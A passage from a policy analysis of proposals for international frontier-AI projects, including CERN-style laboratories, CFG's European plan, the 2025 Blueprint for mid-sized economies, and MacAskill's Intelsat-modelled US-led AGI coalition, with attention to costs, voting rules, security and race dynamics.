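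This body would be an inspectorate, since companies would keep building their own models. The United States could set it up without waiting for China, which makes it far more achievable than a worldwide laboratory. But if the body ordered a slowdown and only American companies obeyed, the result would be the kind of pause Hassabis called useless in January. He would still need an international agreement for a slowdown, which is when the body would matter most.

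### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Any such agreement would have to include the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, explains that the leaders adopted "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, to replace "artificial intelligence". The term therefore covers ordinary AI as well as systems far beyond human ability. The White House did not say what would count as an incident.

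Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States had already asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account called for always keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no such commitment in the written statements that followed.

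Neither the September agreement nor the November talks created a joint project. The two governments have not agreed to share a laboratory, chips or a budget, and they have set no limit on training. If they ever specify the guardrails, these could become the minimum standards Hassabis asked for. The incident channel might help prevent the false alarms that would make a collective off-switch dangerous. But Kratsios objects to international control itself, so better relations with China would not by themselves make a joint laboratory acceptable in Washington. Parallel national rules, which each side could check, would be easier to reconcile with his position.

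### The objection from open science

Critics of the comparison argue that CERN works because its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, have so little commercial or military value that members lose nothing by publishing them. AGI, by contrast, could be worth more than any existing industry and could change the balance of power between states.

The convention gives this objection some support. It limits CERN to pure science, yet it still lets each member withhold any information whose release the member thinks would harm its security. Much of what a government or company knows about building AGI could fall under that exception. A laboratory with the same charter might get money and staff from its strongest members but not the methods it needed most.

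The reasons for pooling resources also differ. European states shared the cost of accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Marcus made a similar case for AI in 2017, when OpenAI had about fifty employees. The leading companies now pay for their own training runs, so a joint project would have to offer them something else, such as protection from being overtaken while they work on safety.

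Hogarth would probably answer that AGI's commercial value is the reason to remove it from the market. That is a good argument for public control, but not evidence that CERN's methods would achieve it. Governments would have to buy out or override some of the world's richest companies, and CERN's history contains no example of that.

Brundage has a better reply, which does not depend on how CERN does its science. He thinks people should separate where a technology is developed from who has power over it. CERN concentrates its machines at one laboratory, while many states decide how to use them. He also mentions electricity networks, which tend towards monopoly, so governments require them to serve everyone. This is the stronger precedent because electricity has enormous commercial value, but a power company operates under one government that can enforce its orders, and an AGI consortium would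 not.

Brundage also argues that names and starting points matter. Nuclear weapons began in a secret military programme, whereas AI began in companies, and he thinks a civilian project could keep it on a better path. He is unsure how to handle military uses, but considers letting the project do some defensive military work. He would divide its technical secrets among separate teams so that no single leak revealed them all, and would release only some of its discoveries. If the coalition later outlawed its competitors as well, it would keep CERN's shared ownership and joint decisions but lose its open publication, ban on military work and tolerance of rivals.

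The CERN analogy is strongest for projects that do not try to build AGI first. CERN's founders made cooperation easier by choosing a branch of nuclear physics that had no direct use in weapons. In AI, the nearest equivalent may be safety research, for which Ho and colleagues used CERN as a model, or research tools for universities. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) proposes publicly funded frontier systems that academics could use free up to a basic level, and would apply to use for larger projects. Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician, hopes that the European Union and Canada might lead.

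He wants scientists to have an alternative to private companies, whose strongest models are often available only to their own researchers and chosen partners. He writes that public AI could not stop companies from pursuing scientific results. CFG's *CERN for AI*, a European plan for trustworthy AI, also uses the name for a laboratory that would build its own models. Such projects could fail to keep up with the companies, but they could begin without the whole world's consent.

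### How much depends on the missing details

| Proposal | What the body would do | Work outside it |
|---|---|---|
| CERN itself | Run particle accelerators | Free |
| Marcus, 2017 | Teach machines to read | Not discussed; no ban proposed |
| Hogarth, 2023 | Build God-like AI on a secure "island" | Illegal |
| Brundage, late 2024 | Build frontier AI in stages | Open; perhaps illegal later |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Take the last steps to AGI | Open |
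| Hassabis, July 2026 | Examine companies' models | Free, subject to checks |
| Koukoulopoulos, 2026 | Provide AI for academic research | Free |

Whether a CERN for AGI would concentrate too much authority depends first on whether AGI work outside it is legal. A laboratory with strong rivals would have limited power even if its director were careless. If it had no rivals, its voting rules would matter a great deal, and CERN's would be hard to transfer. CERN charges member states according to national income and gives each one vote. The United States and China together account for roughly two-fifths of world income, so in a worldwide laboratory with the same rules they would owe about two-fifths of the budget, before any cap, and have two of nearly 200 votes. Neither is likely to accept that, but if votes were allocated by contributions of money or chips, smaller members would lose the protection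 that makes CERN's model attractive.

Moving AGI development from companies to governments could also remove an existing check on power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely developer to become a de facto world government, because its own state is much stronger and can monitor it and take it over. Those constraints do not apply to a project run by governments. Members of a consortium could restrain one another, but only if no single member had most of the chips and most of the military force. Brundage acknowledges that a badly designed project could concentrate power. He would require wider approval for more serious decisions, and suggests giving some of those decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no company or secret national project to protect.

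Most of these proposals avoid confident master planning because they specify so little. Brundage lists what he does not know, and expects his stages to overlap and change. Hassabis's phrase "the final steps" does rest on a large assumption, that developers could recognise those steps before taking them. Brundage avoids the term AGI partly because he expects smooth progress, with no clear line between before and after. If he is right, any company could always say it was too early to hand over its work, and the leading company would have the most reason to say so.

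A country can be kept out by the choice of founding members as well as by a ban. CERN requires every member to approve a new one. If a laboratory founded by the United States and its allies adopted that rule, each founder could veto China's entry. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with early roles for its intelligence partners and for countries important to chip-making, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes all countries will eventually join and thinks the question of China cannot wait long, but a unanimity rule would let any founder delay China's entry indefinitely.

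Brundage asks how his project could wind down gracefully if it failed, and has no answer yet. CERN's convention would offer little help. If CERN dissolved, the host country would settle its affairs and the members would divide any surplus in proportion to what they had paid. Model weights can't be divided this way, because half a set is useless. Either every member would leave with a complete copy, or the host would have to delete the weights, and nobody can yet verify such a deletion.

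## Pooled projects that leave rivals free: the European CERN for AI and the 2025 Blueprint

Two detailed plans would have countries build frontier AI together while American and Chinese companies stayed free to build their own. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, designed a European CERN for AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies. Neither plan sets AGI as its target. CFG's laboratory would develop trustworthy "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that handle many kinds of task. The Blueprint's partnership would develop frontier models, though Abecassis and colleagues think human-level AI is plausible in the near future.

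### CFG's design for a European laboratory

In 2024 CFG put the cost of its laboratory at €30–35 billion over three years, with a central estimate of €31.5 billion. Of that, €24.5 billion would pay for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, the equipment to connect them, and buildings with power and cooling. Each unit contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 between them at the time, mostly of an older generation. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year, would cost another €4.5 billion.

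Most of the staff would work at a single talent hub, in a city where researchers from abroad would want to live. The chips would go to one to five separate campuses with plenty of space and steady power. CFG opposes giving every member a share of the hardware, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data and long distances slow them down. That will disappoint governments that want a data centre at home in return for their money.

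CFG's proposed laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. CFG does not want it to copy the American companies, which have more experience and better hardware. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), CFG's follow-up report, proposes accepting a success rate of one programme in ten. It also proposes reserving at least a quarter of staff spending and computing power for fundamental research, which might otherwise lose out to projects with quicker commercial returns.

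The programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that created a forerunner of the internet. Each programme would have a director with wide freedom to hire and award grants. Directors would first spend three months defending their plans before independent experts, and programmes would end after five to seven years. Partner institutions across Europe would do much of the open research, which would give more countries a share of the work. Teams inside the laboratory would handle sensitive projects and the largest models.

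Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research shared by governments and companies. They think this form combines public accountability with flexible governance, can draw money from varied sources, and can start work quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking responsible for the EU's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it, whereas treaty organisations usually take years to set up. A Joint Undertaking can also admit non-EU countries and pay competitive salaries. But EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules, and EU auditors reported that it had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36, while the proposed laboratory would need 3,000.

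Member states would govern the laboratory through a board with one representative from each country. A country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint and replace the executive director, set the terms of membership, and approve important decisions to scale up or release a model. The executive director would run daily operations and could overrule or dismiss the other directors.

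CFG's 2024 report called for strong leadership in three areas: research, infrastructure and politics. A famous scientist would attract talent, someone from the technology industry would get the data centres built, and a chief executive or chair would deal with governments.

Two expert boards would work independently of the executive director. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and their release, and check that staff followed the safety rules. Neither could stop a training run, so that decision would rest with the director and the member states. Still, unlike MAGIC's members, the member states would get technical advice from people whose jobs did not depend on the director.

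Petropoulos and colleagues also propose a plan for changing the governance. It would specify beforehand which advances in AI should trigger new checks, so that members would not have to invent those checks under great pressure.

The project would have two security tiers, based on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Most work would be fairly open, at levels 1 and 2. The upper tier, for dangerous models and sensitive research, would meet levels 3 and 4. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, but only level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority ones. A great power that made stealing the best European model a top priority could therefore probably do so. CFG accepts that the upper tier may eventually need level 5.

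The laboratory would at first publish its model weights. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to vetted companies, and it would offer the most dangerous models only through remote access. Licensing looks like the weak point, since a thief could target the least secure company.

Companies would contribute money, data and experience in building data centres, and could receive part of the intellectual property from programmes they funded. They would advise on governance but have no vote. CFG worries that some companies would sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and it would rely on the laboratory's leaders to prevent this.

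Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. Full members would have votes and access to the upper security tier, while partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work. The board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access or expel it for reasons such as passing technology to outsiders without permission.

The Commission was less welcoming to Switzerland, which hosts the original CERN. A spokeswoman said in early 2025 that the initiative was "normally" for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Max Reddel of CFG thought Switzerland still had a chance because nobody had chosen the sites. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, expected the decision to depend entirely on politics. The EU already keeps non-members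 out of some projects in strategic fields such as cybersecurity, so a laboratory under EU law could lose a strong research partner simply because it is not a member state.

### What the EU has funded instead

By late 2026 the EU was putting most of its AI infrastructure money into data centres for many users. It already had 19 "AI factories" attached to supercomputers, a €2.6 billion investment according to EuroHPC JU. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". The Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

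Little of the public money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on the bloc's next long-term budget. The timetable has also slipped. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but the updated notice, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

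| | CFG's CERN for AI | Gigafactory call of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly committed at the start | €30 billion hoped for; about €1 billion of EU money firm |
| Chips | 400,000 | At least 600,000, if all seven sites go ahead |
| Sites | One talent hub, one to five campuses | Up to seven |
| Who runs them | One laboratory under its member states | Separate consortia |
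| Purpose | Research on trustworthy AI, including large models | Computing time for many users |

The gigafactories would thus have more chips than CFG asked for, but no joint laboratory to use them. Under EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the consortia build and operate the sites, while EuroHPC and some member states buy computing time. Governments could later reserve enough of that time for a joint laboratory, since the three largest sites would each have at least 100,000 chips and a CFG campus would have about 80,000. The governments would still need to hire the researchers and agree on who directs them.

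Europe would also still depend on the United States for chips, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware.

RAISE, a separate scheme, is meant to give scientists across Europe access to large-scale AI. Its core is €107 million in research grants, less than half a percent of the budget CFG proposed, and it links existing centres instead of founding a new one, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. When the Commission presented its strategy for AI in science in October 2025, Reddel objected that it was "trying to do too many things at once". In Centre for Future Generations' *The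 RAISE trilemma*, he urged the EU to choose between giving academics computing power, setting up an agency like ARPA, and building a real frontier laboratory.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, made a harsher complaint in February 2026. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they wrote that the Commission was taking a popular idea and changing its meaning. In their view, CERN succeeded because it rests on a treaty, takes only public money, is independent of industry and any single government, and has secure funding for decades. It also brings people together in one place and later sends them home with new skills, and each country has both a scientific and a political delegate on its council.

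Their complaint is fair about the gigafactories, since private consortia will run those sites and the public money is neither secure nor long-term. But CFG's laboratory would fail several of the same tests, because it would be an EU body, take company money and have a board made up only of political representatives. The treaty Hoos and Irgens want would give a laboratory more independence, but CFG's would be set up sooner. If frontier AI keeps advancing this fast, CFG's choice seems better for the first few years, and members could negotiate a treaty once the laboratory was working.

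### The Blueprint's case for mid-sized economies

Hoos is also one of the Blueprint's 29 authors, as is Yoshua Bengio. The Blueprint addresses "AI bridge powers", its term for countries with significant AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers might copy its data, raise prices or cut off service. Or it can limit its use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

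A cut-off occurred seven months later, in June 2026, when the United States government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Leicht (2026) observed in *The Moonshot* that the effects on American allies were not even a serious consideration.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. They count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China, and only 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. These totals probably leave out many chips, since CFG says Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The shares are more useful than the totals, and moderate errors would not close such a wide gap.

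The cost of training is the main reason to pool resources. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimated $480 million for the leading training run of 2025 and multiply by 2.4 each year, the average growth from 2016 to 2024. That gives about $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The price of the leading computer cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. Training costs the same no matter how many people later use the model. A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. If ten countries split the cost of the 2028 run equally, each would pay $660 million, and each could then pay to run the model as much as it needed.

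The case for talent rests on a count of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 of whom come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The researchers are the most-cited people tagged "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025. Because meeting either condition is enough, the 87 include people from other countries who now work in the United States or China, such as a Canadian at a Californian company, whom a joint project would have to persuade to move. Abecassis and colleagues do not report how many of the 87 already work outside the United States and China, which would be a better guide to the available talent. Citations also build up over a career, so the list may favour senior academics over the younger engineers who train the newest models.

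The partnership would have a "semi-distributed" structure, with fewer core facilities than member countries. Some training could run across data centres in several countries, though Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated computing performs better. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner, and security concerns could limit what some of them saw.

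The partnership would also fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, each of a different kind. Abecassis and colleagues think that further progress in areas such as reasoning may require new algorithms as well as more chips, and that a project without shareholders would be freer to look for those algorithms.

The Blueprint leaves much of the project's constitution for the founders to write. They would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They would also have to write the voting rules, since the Blueprint offers only the principle that governments should oversee appointed leaders who can act quickly. These gaps keep the proposal open to many countries, but a government could not tell from it how much influence its money would buy.

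### Could such a project reach the frontier?

The cost projection of $1.1 billion for 2026 has proved a poor guide to the size of the budget, because it covers a single training run and leaves out staff. By June 2026, according to Leicht, Anthropic was paying its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than two and a half times the $5.7 billion that the Blueprint projected for buying the leading cluster of 2026. Anthropic can use the cluster for many training runs and for serving customers, so the rent does not disprove the estimate for a single run, but a frontier developer clearly has to pay for much more than one run.

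Abecassis and colleagues recognize this. They warn that their data have serious limitations, that developers may make several such runs a year, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. They conclude that the infrastructure would need tens of billions of dollars.

Leicht, who writes on AI policy for countries outside the United States and China, thinks the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Some $275–300 billion would buy about 3 million chips and their data centres. Another $65 billion would go on staff. A further $80 billion would go on what he calls bribes to keep voters' support, such as energy subsidies and payments to regions with data centres. Most of the rest would pay for rented computing power, energy and the purchase of existing AI companies.

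Leicht and CFG both plan for a staff of about 3,000. Leicht budgets $40 billion over four years for the main technical staff alone, or about $3.3 million per person a year, roughly six times CFG's average. He argues that because a public project has no valuable shares to offer, it must match American pay packages in cash. He admits that his numbers could be far off, but even a third of his total would be more than four times CFG's budget.

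Abecassis and colleagues address the problem of cost by citing DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the well-known low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and omit the earlier experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. Mistral is also a weak example because, as McNeil reported in July 2026, it had not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals.

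A late entrant would have trouble getting those agents at first. Anthropic has restricted the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones, and other companies might do the same. The project would do its early research with slower tools. Leicht expects the project to catch up by hiring people who know the leading companies' methods. But those companies increasingly compartmentalize their research, so each recruit will bring less knowledge.

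Chips could be an even greater obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues assume continued access to American hardware, and mention this mainly in the notes. Leicht takes the danger of a cut-off more seriously, because a government that restricts its best models might also refuse to sell chips to a project trying to reproduce them. He suggests a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold the European lithography machines that American chip companies depend on if the United States stopped the sales. He considers this highly risky. It would also need allies willing to resist American pressure. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia.

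The sharpest disagreement is over the value of a project that falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think it would still produce trained people, better data and stronger public institutions, and give members more weight in negotiations. Leicht argues that it would be nearly worthless as protection, because if the United States withheld its best systems, a model some months behind would not close the gap, and if it kept selling them, countries would do better to buy.

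This leaves out a plausible middle case, in which Washington withholds only the newest models or threatens a cut-off during a trade dispute. A hospital or tax office could manage with a home-built model that was six months old, which would weaken the threat. Leicht grants that such models reduce American leverage a little and suit work that does not need a frontier model. But he is probably right that they would not protect a country against an opponent with much better military AI.

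Chatham House takes a position between them. It expects that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader", but thinks pooling can still bring some autonomy and bargaining power. Countries could also specialise in a part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, or combine several suppliers. Leicht also doubts that governments will ever pay for his project, and for now prefers deals that secure access to American models. Based on evidence from 2026, CFG's budget could pay for a serious research laboratory that trains large models, but probably not for one that keeps up with the leading companies.

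### Power, planning, outsiders and exit

Neither plan would concentrate much authority over AI worldwide, because the members would control a small share of the world's computing power and companies elsewhere could keep building AI. Power would be more concentrated inside CFG's laboratory, where votes weighted by investment would favour the largest contributors and the board would have no formal outside overseer, although EU auditors do report on Joint Undertakings. Abecassis and colleagues leave the question of internal power almost entirely to the founders.

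Both plans also avoid most of the dangers of confident master planning, because they spread money over several approaches on the expectation that many will fail. CFG's largest fixed commitment is its hardware, which stays useful for about four years. Leicht's version is much more rigid. It would commit almost everything to the method American companies already use, because no other method is known to reach the frontier. So a project that tried harder to catch up would lose much of the variety that makes the two plans attractive.

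Neither plan would take away any company's or country's right to build its own AI, but both limit who can join. CFG would reserve full membership for trusted allies, and the Blueprint is aimed at countries that already have substantial AI resources. Poorer countries might receive access or join as research partners, but would probably have little say.

The proposals contain few rules for leaving. Petropoulos and colleagues write more about expulsion than withdrawal, and cite CERN's minimum commitment of seven years as a model for stable funding. The Blueprint has no withdrawal clause. Leicht wants members to commit most of their contributions irrevocably, so that the United States cannot lure them away one at a time. A country that left any of these projects would lose its investment and access, but it could still build AI alone or with other partners, which a monopoly would not allow.

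### Would another competitor add a check or speed the race?

Abecassis and colleagues expect a third centre of frontier AI to stop the United States and China from setting the rules alone. Its members would have different interests, so they would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. They also predict a "race to the top", in which companies adopt safer practices to keep scarce researchers from leaving for the public project. This is possible, but they offer no evidence that companies have changed their practices for this reason, and Leicht's estimate of what it would take to hire those researchers suggests that pay matters to them at least as much as safety.

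The opposite worry is that a new competitor would leave the others less time for caution. How much less depends on how far it is behind the leader. If the leading developer is six months ahead of the second, it can spend up to six months on extra safety work without being overtaken. A public project nine months behind the leader would not change that, but one only three months behind would cut the margin in half. The follower that Leicht dismisses would therefore do little to speed the race, while the successful project he describes could speed it considerably. In formal models of an AI race, too, extra competitors can raise the danger.

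A project in third or fourth place could still act as a check. Its scientists would know how to train large models, so they could test companies' safety claims and advise governments that had no other source of expertise. CFG's focus on neglected safety research fits this role well. But its plan to publish early models and methods could help the leading companies, which have the chips to exploit a new idea fastest.

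Another strong developer would complicate any agreement to slow down, because three powers would have three pairs to verify instead of one. The lithography machines in Leicht's coercion shield are also among the best tools for enforcing a worldwide limit on chips, and a coalition that used them to secure its own supply would find it harder to use them to enforce a limit on everyone.

Members could reduce this problem by promising from the start to join any verified limit that the United States and China both accepted. The Blueprint contains no such promise, though the safety framework that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would be a natural place for one. Governments would find the promise hard to keep after committing $500 billion to catching up. It would be easier to keep under CFG's €31.5 billion proposal, since they could halt their largest training runs and still use the laboratory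 for safety research.

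## Intelsat for AGI: a coalition led by the United States

CFG's laboratory and the Blueprint's partnership would both work without the United States and leave American companies free to compete. In January 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, instead proposed that the United States and eight allies build AGI together. Members would not allow the largest models to be trained outside the project without its approval. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation, in which the United States began with a majority of the votes and accepted a cap on its share in 1973. That bargain held, and MacAskill hopes for a similar one over AGI.

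### A partnership the United States did not need

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes a leading power that chose to take on partners. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked aides how to win the space race. One answer was a satellite network for the whole world, which would carry American culture to developing countries and help keep them from communism. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system only for rich countries. AT&T was working on satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator and need simpler stations.

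In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half its shares and the public owned the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In August 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Members paid for the satellites and received returns in proportion to their expected use. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

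The Intelsat talks lasted only two years, partly because few countries took part. The United States left out the United Nations and the developing countries, since it expected the Soviet Union to stall and poorer countries to ask for one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

Votes depended on telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The treaty's annex, as printed in the UK Treaty Series (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966), lists 61.0 percent, which fits the guarantee better. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, so the American share could shrink to 83 percent of its original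 size. That would reduce a share of 61.0 percent to 50.6, while a share of 60.1 would fall just below half.

With more than half the votes, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. For fourteen important matters, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. The other members had 39 points between them, so these decisions needed the support of both the United States and some of the others. On a few of these matters, such as contracts and launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously.

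### The new terms of 1973

The allies accepted American control because the treaty promised to replace it. According to UK Treaty Series, Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government had to call a conference within three months of receiving them. Members would try to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Whatever their form, the permanent arrangements had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments, and give every member a chance to contribute to general policy.

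The talks began on time in February 1969, but it took three conferences, and a year of drafting based on a compromise from Japan and Australia, to produce a text in May 1971. The text took effect on 12 February 1973. The interim terms applied until then, so the three-year delay did not disadvantage the United States.

The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), limited each board member to 40 percent of the votes. The board had about twenty governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block both. Every state also had one vote in a separate assembly. Comsat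 stopped managing the system in 1979.

The new agreement kept the 1964 agreement's language about a single worldwide system, but let members build separate systems for international traffic if they first consulted Intelsat's assembly, which could only make recommendations. Members didn't have to consult it about satellites used solely for national security. Countries soon used this freedom. Forethought recounts that Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced prices down, and because Intelsat could not charge different customers different rates, poor countries benefited too. But after the Cold War the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill, and members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

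Members could also leave on three months' notice under either treaty. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice on 10 September 1976, and its membership ended on 10 December. The People's Republic of China joined the following August.

MacAskill and Hadshar explain the American concession as a trade, in which the United States agreed to give up some control later in exchange for control early on. American officials expected their technological lead to shrink, and the decisions they cared about most, above all the type of satellite, came early. Forethought acknowledges that the same trade may not appeal to a country whose lead is growing, as a lead in AGI might. The United States also could not use communications satellites to stop Europeans from launching their own, whereas a country with the only superintelligence might be able to stop its rivals from catching up.

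The United States would also depend more on its allies for AI than it did for Intelsat. In the 1960s it had its own rockets and satellites, and needed other countries mainly for radio frequencies and ground stations. For AI it depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines used to produce them. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this dependence to get allies better terms, though it might also slow the talks.

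### Nine founders and their shares

MacAskill set out his own design in the 2026 note. His definition of AGI is stricter than most because it also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would then go on to develop superintelligence.

The founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes already share secrets, and the other four countries' role in chipmaking gives them bargaining power. The eight founders other than the United States would first form a coalition and then approach it. Other countries and large companies could buy in later.

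Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps on favourable terms in return for its chip factories. China could join too, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept that. Taiwan also left Intelsat before the People's Republic of China joined. Taiwan's departure did not threaten Intelsat's supply of satellites, but an AGI project that offended Taiwan could lose its most important supplier.

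Members would invest in proportion to their equity:

| Holder | Equity | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Companies could buy equity and collect profits but not vote. Each country with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a governor on the board. MacAskill does not specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 percent. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent, too little for a seat.

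The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, much as Comsat hired satellite makers. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He wants a lead big enough that the project could stop for a few months at the most dangerous stage without a rival overtaking it. He also argues that time is more useful once AI systems can do safety research, so he would reach that point early and then slow down.

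MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, based on the growth of computing power, while the Blueprint's cost trend gives about $38 billion for 2030. For one run, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion at MacAskill's figure and under $6 billion at the Blueprint's. These allies could easily afford the lower sum, but the United States could also easily cover it without them.

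### The ban above 10^27 FLOP

The note contains three versions of the ban on outside work. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the longer explanation, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", meaning models that could do AI research. The draft treaty in the appendix sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP and allows larger runs only if the project approves and the developer accepts oversight to check that the model cannot do much to automate AI research.

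At the rate used earlier for MAGIC, a run at the limit of 10^27 FLOP would occupy a million H100s for about a month. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, so it would affect only the few largest developers. It would also become weaker as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, developers could stay within the limit and still reach, by 2029, a capability that took 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2026. The project could change the limit as it learned more.

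The condition about AI research comes from another part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. The main worry is AI that can do AI research, because it could speed up its own improvement. Such narrow restrictions would leave outsiders far more freedom than MAGIC would, and industry might object less. But many useful products need the same skills as AI research, such as writing code and reasoning about experiments, and MacAskill is not sure that anyone can separate the ability to do AI research from these useful abilities.

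Countries that stayed out would be "in good standing" if they verifiably refrained from large unapproved runs and from attacks on members. Forethought proposes offering these countries cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in products made with AI, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the 10 percent of equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If all of the roughly 190 countries qualified, one with 1 percent of the world's people would own about 0.08 percent of the project.

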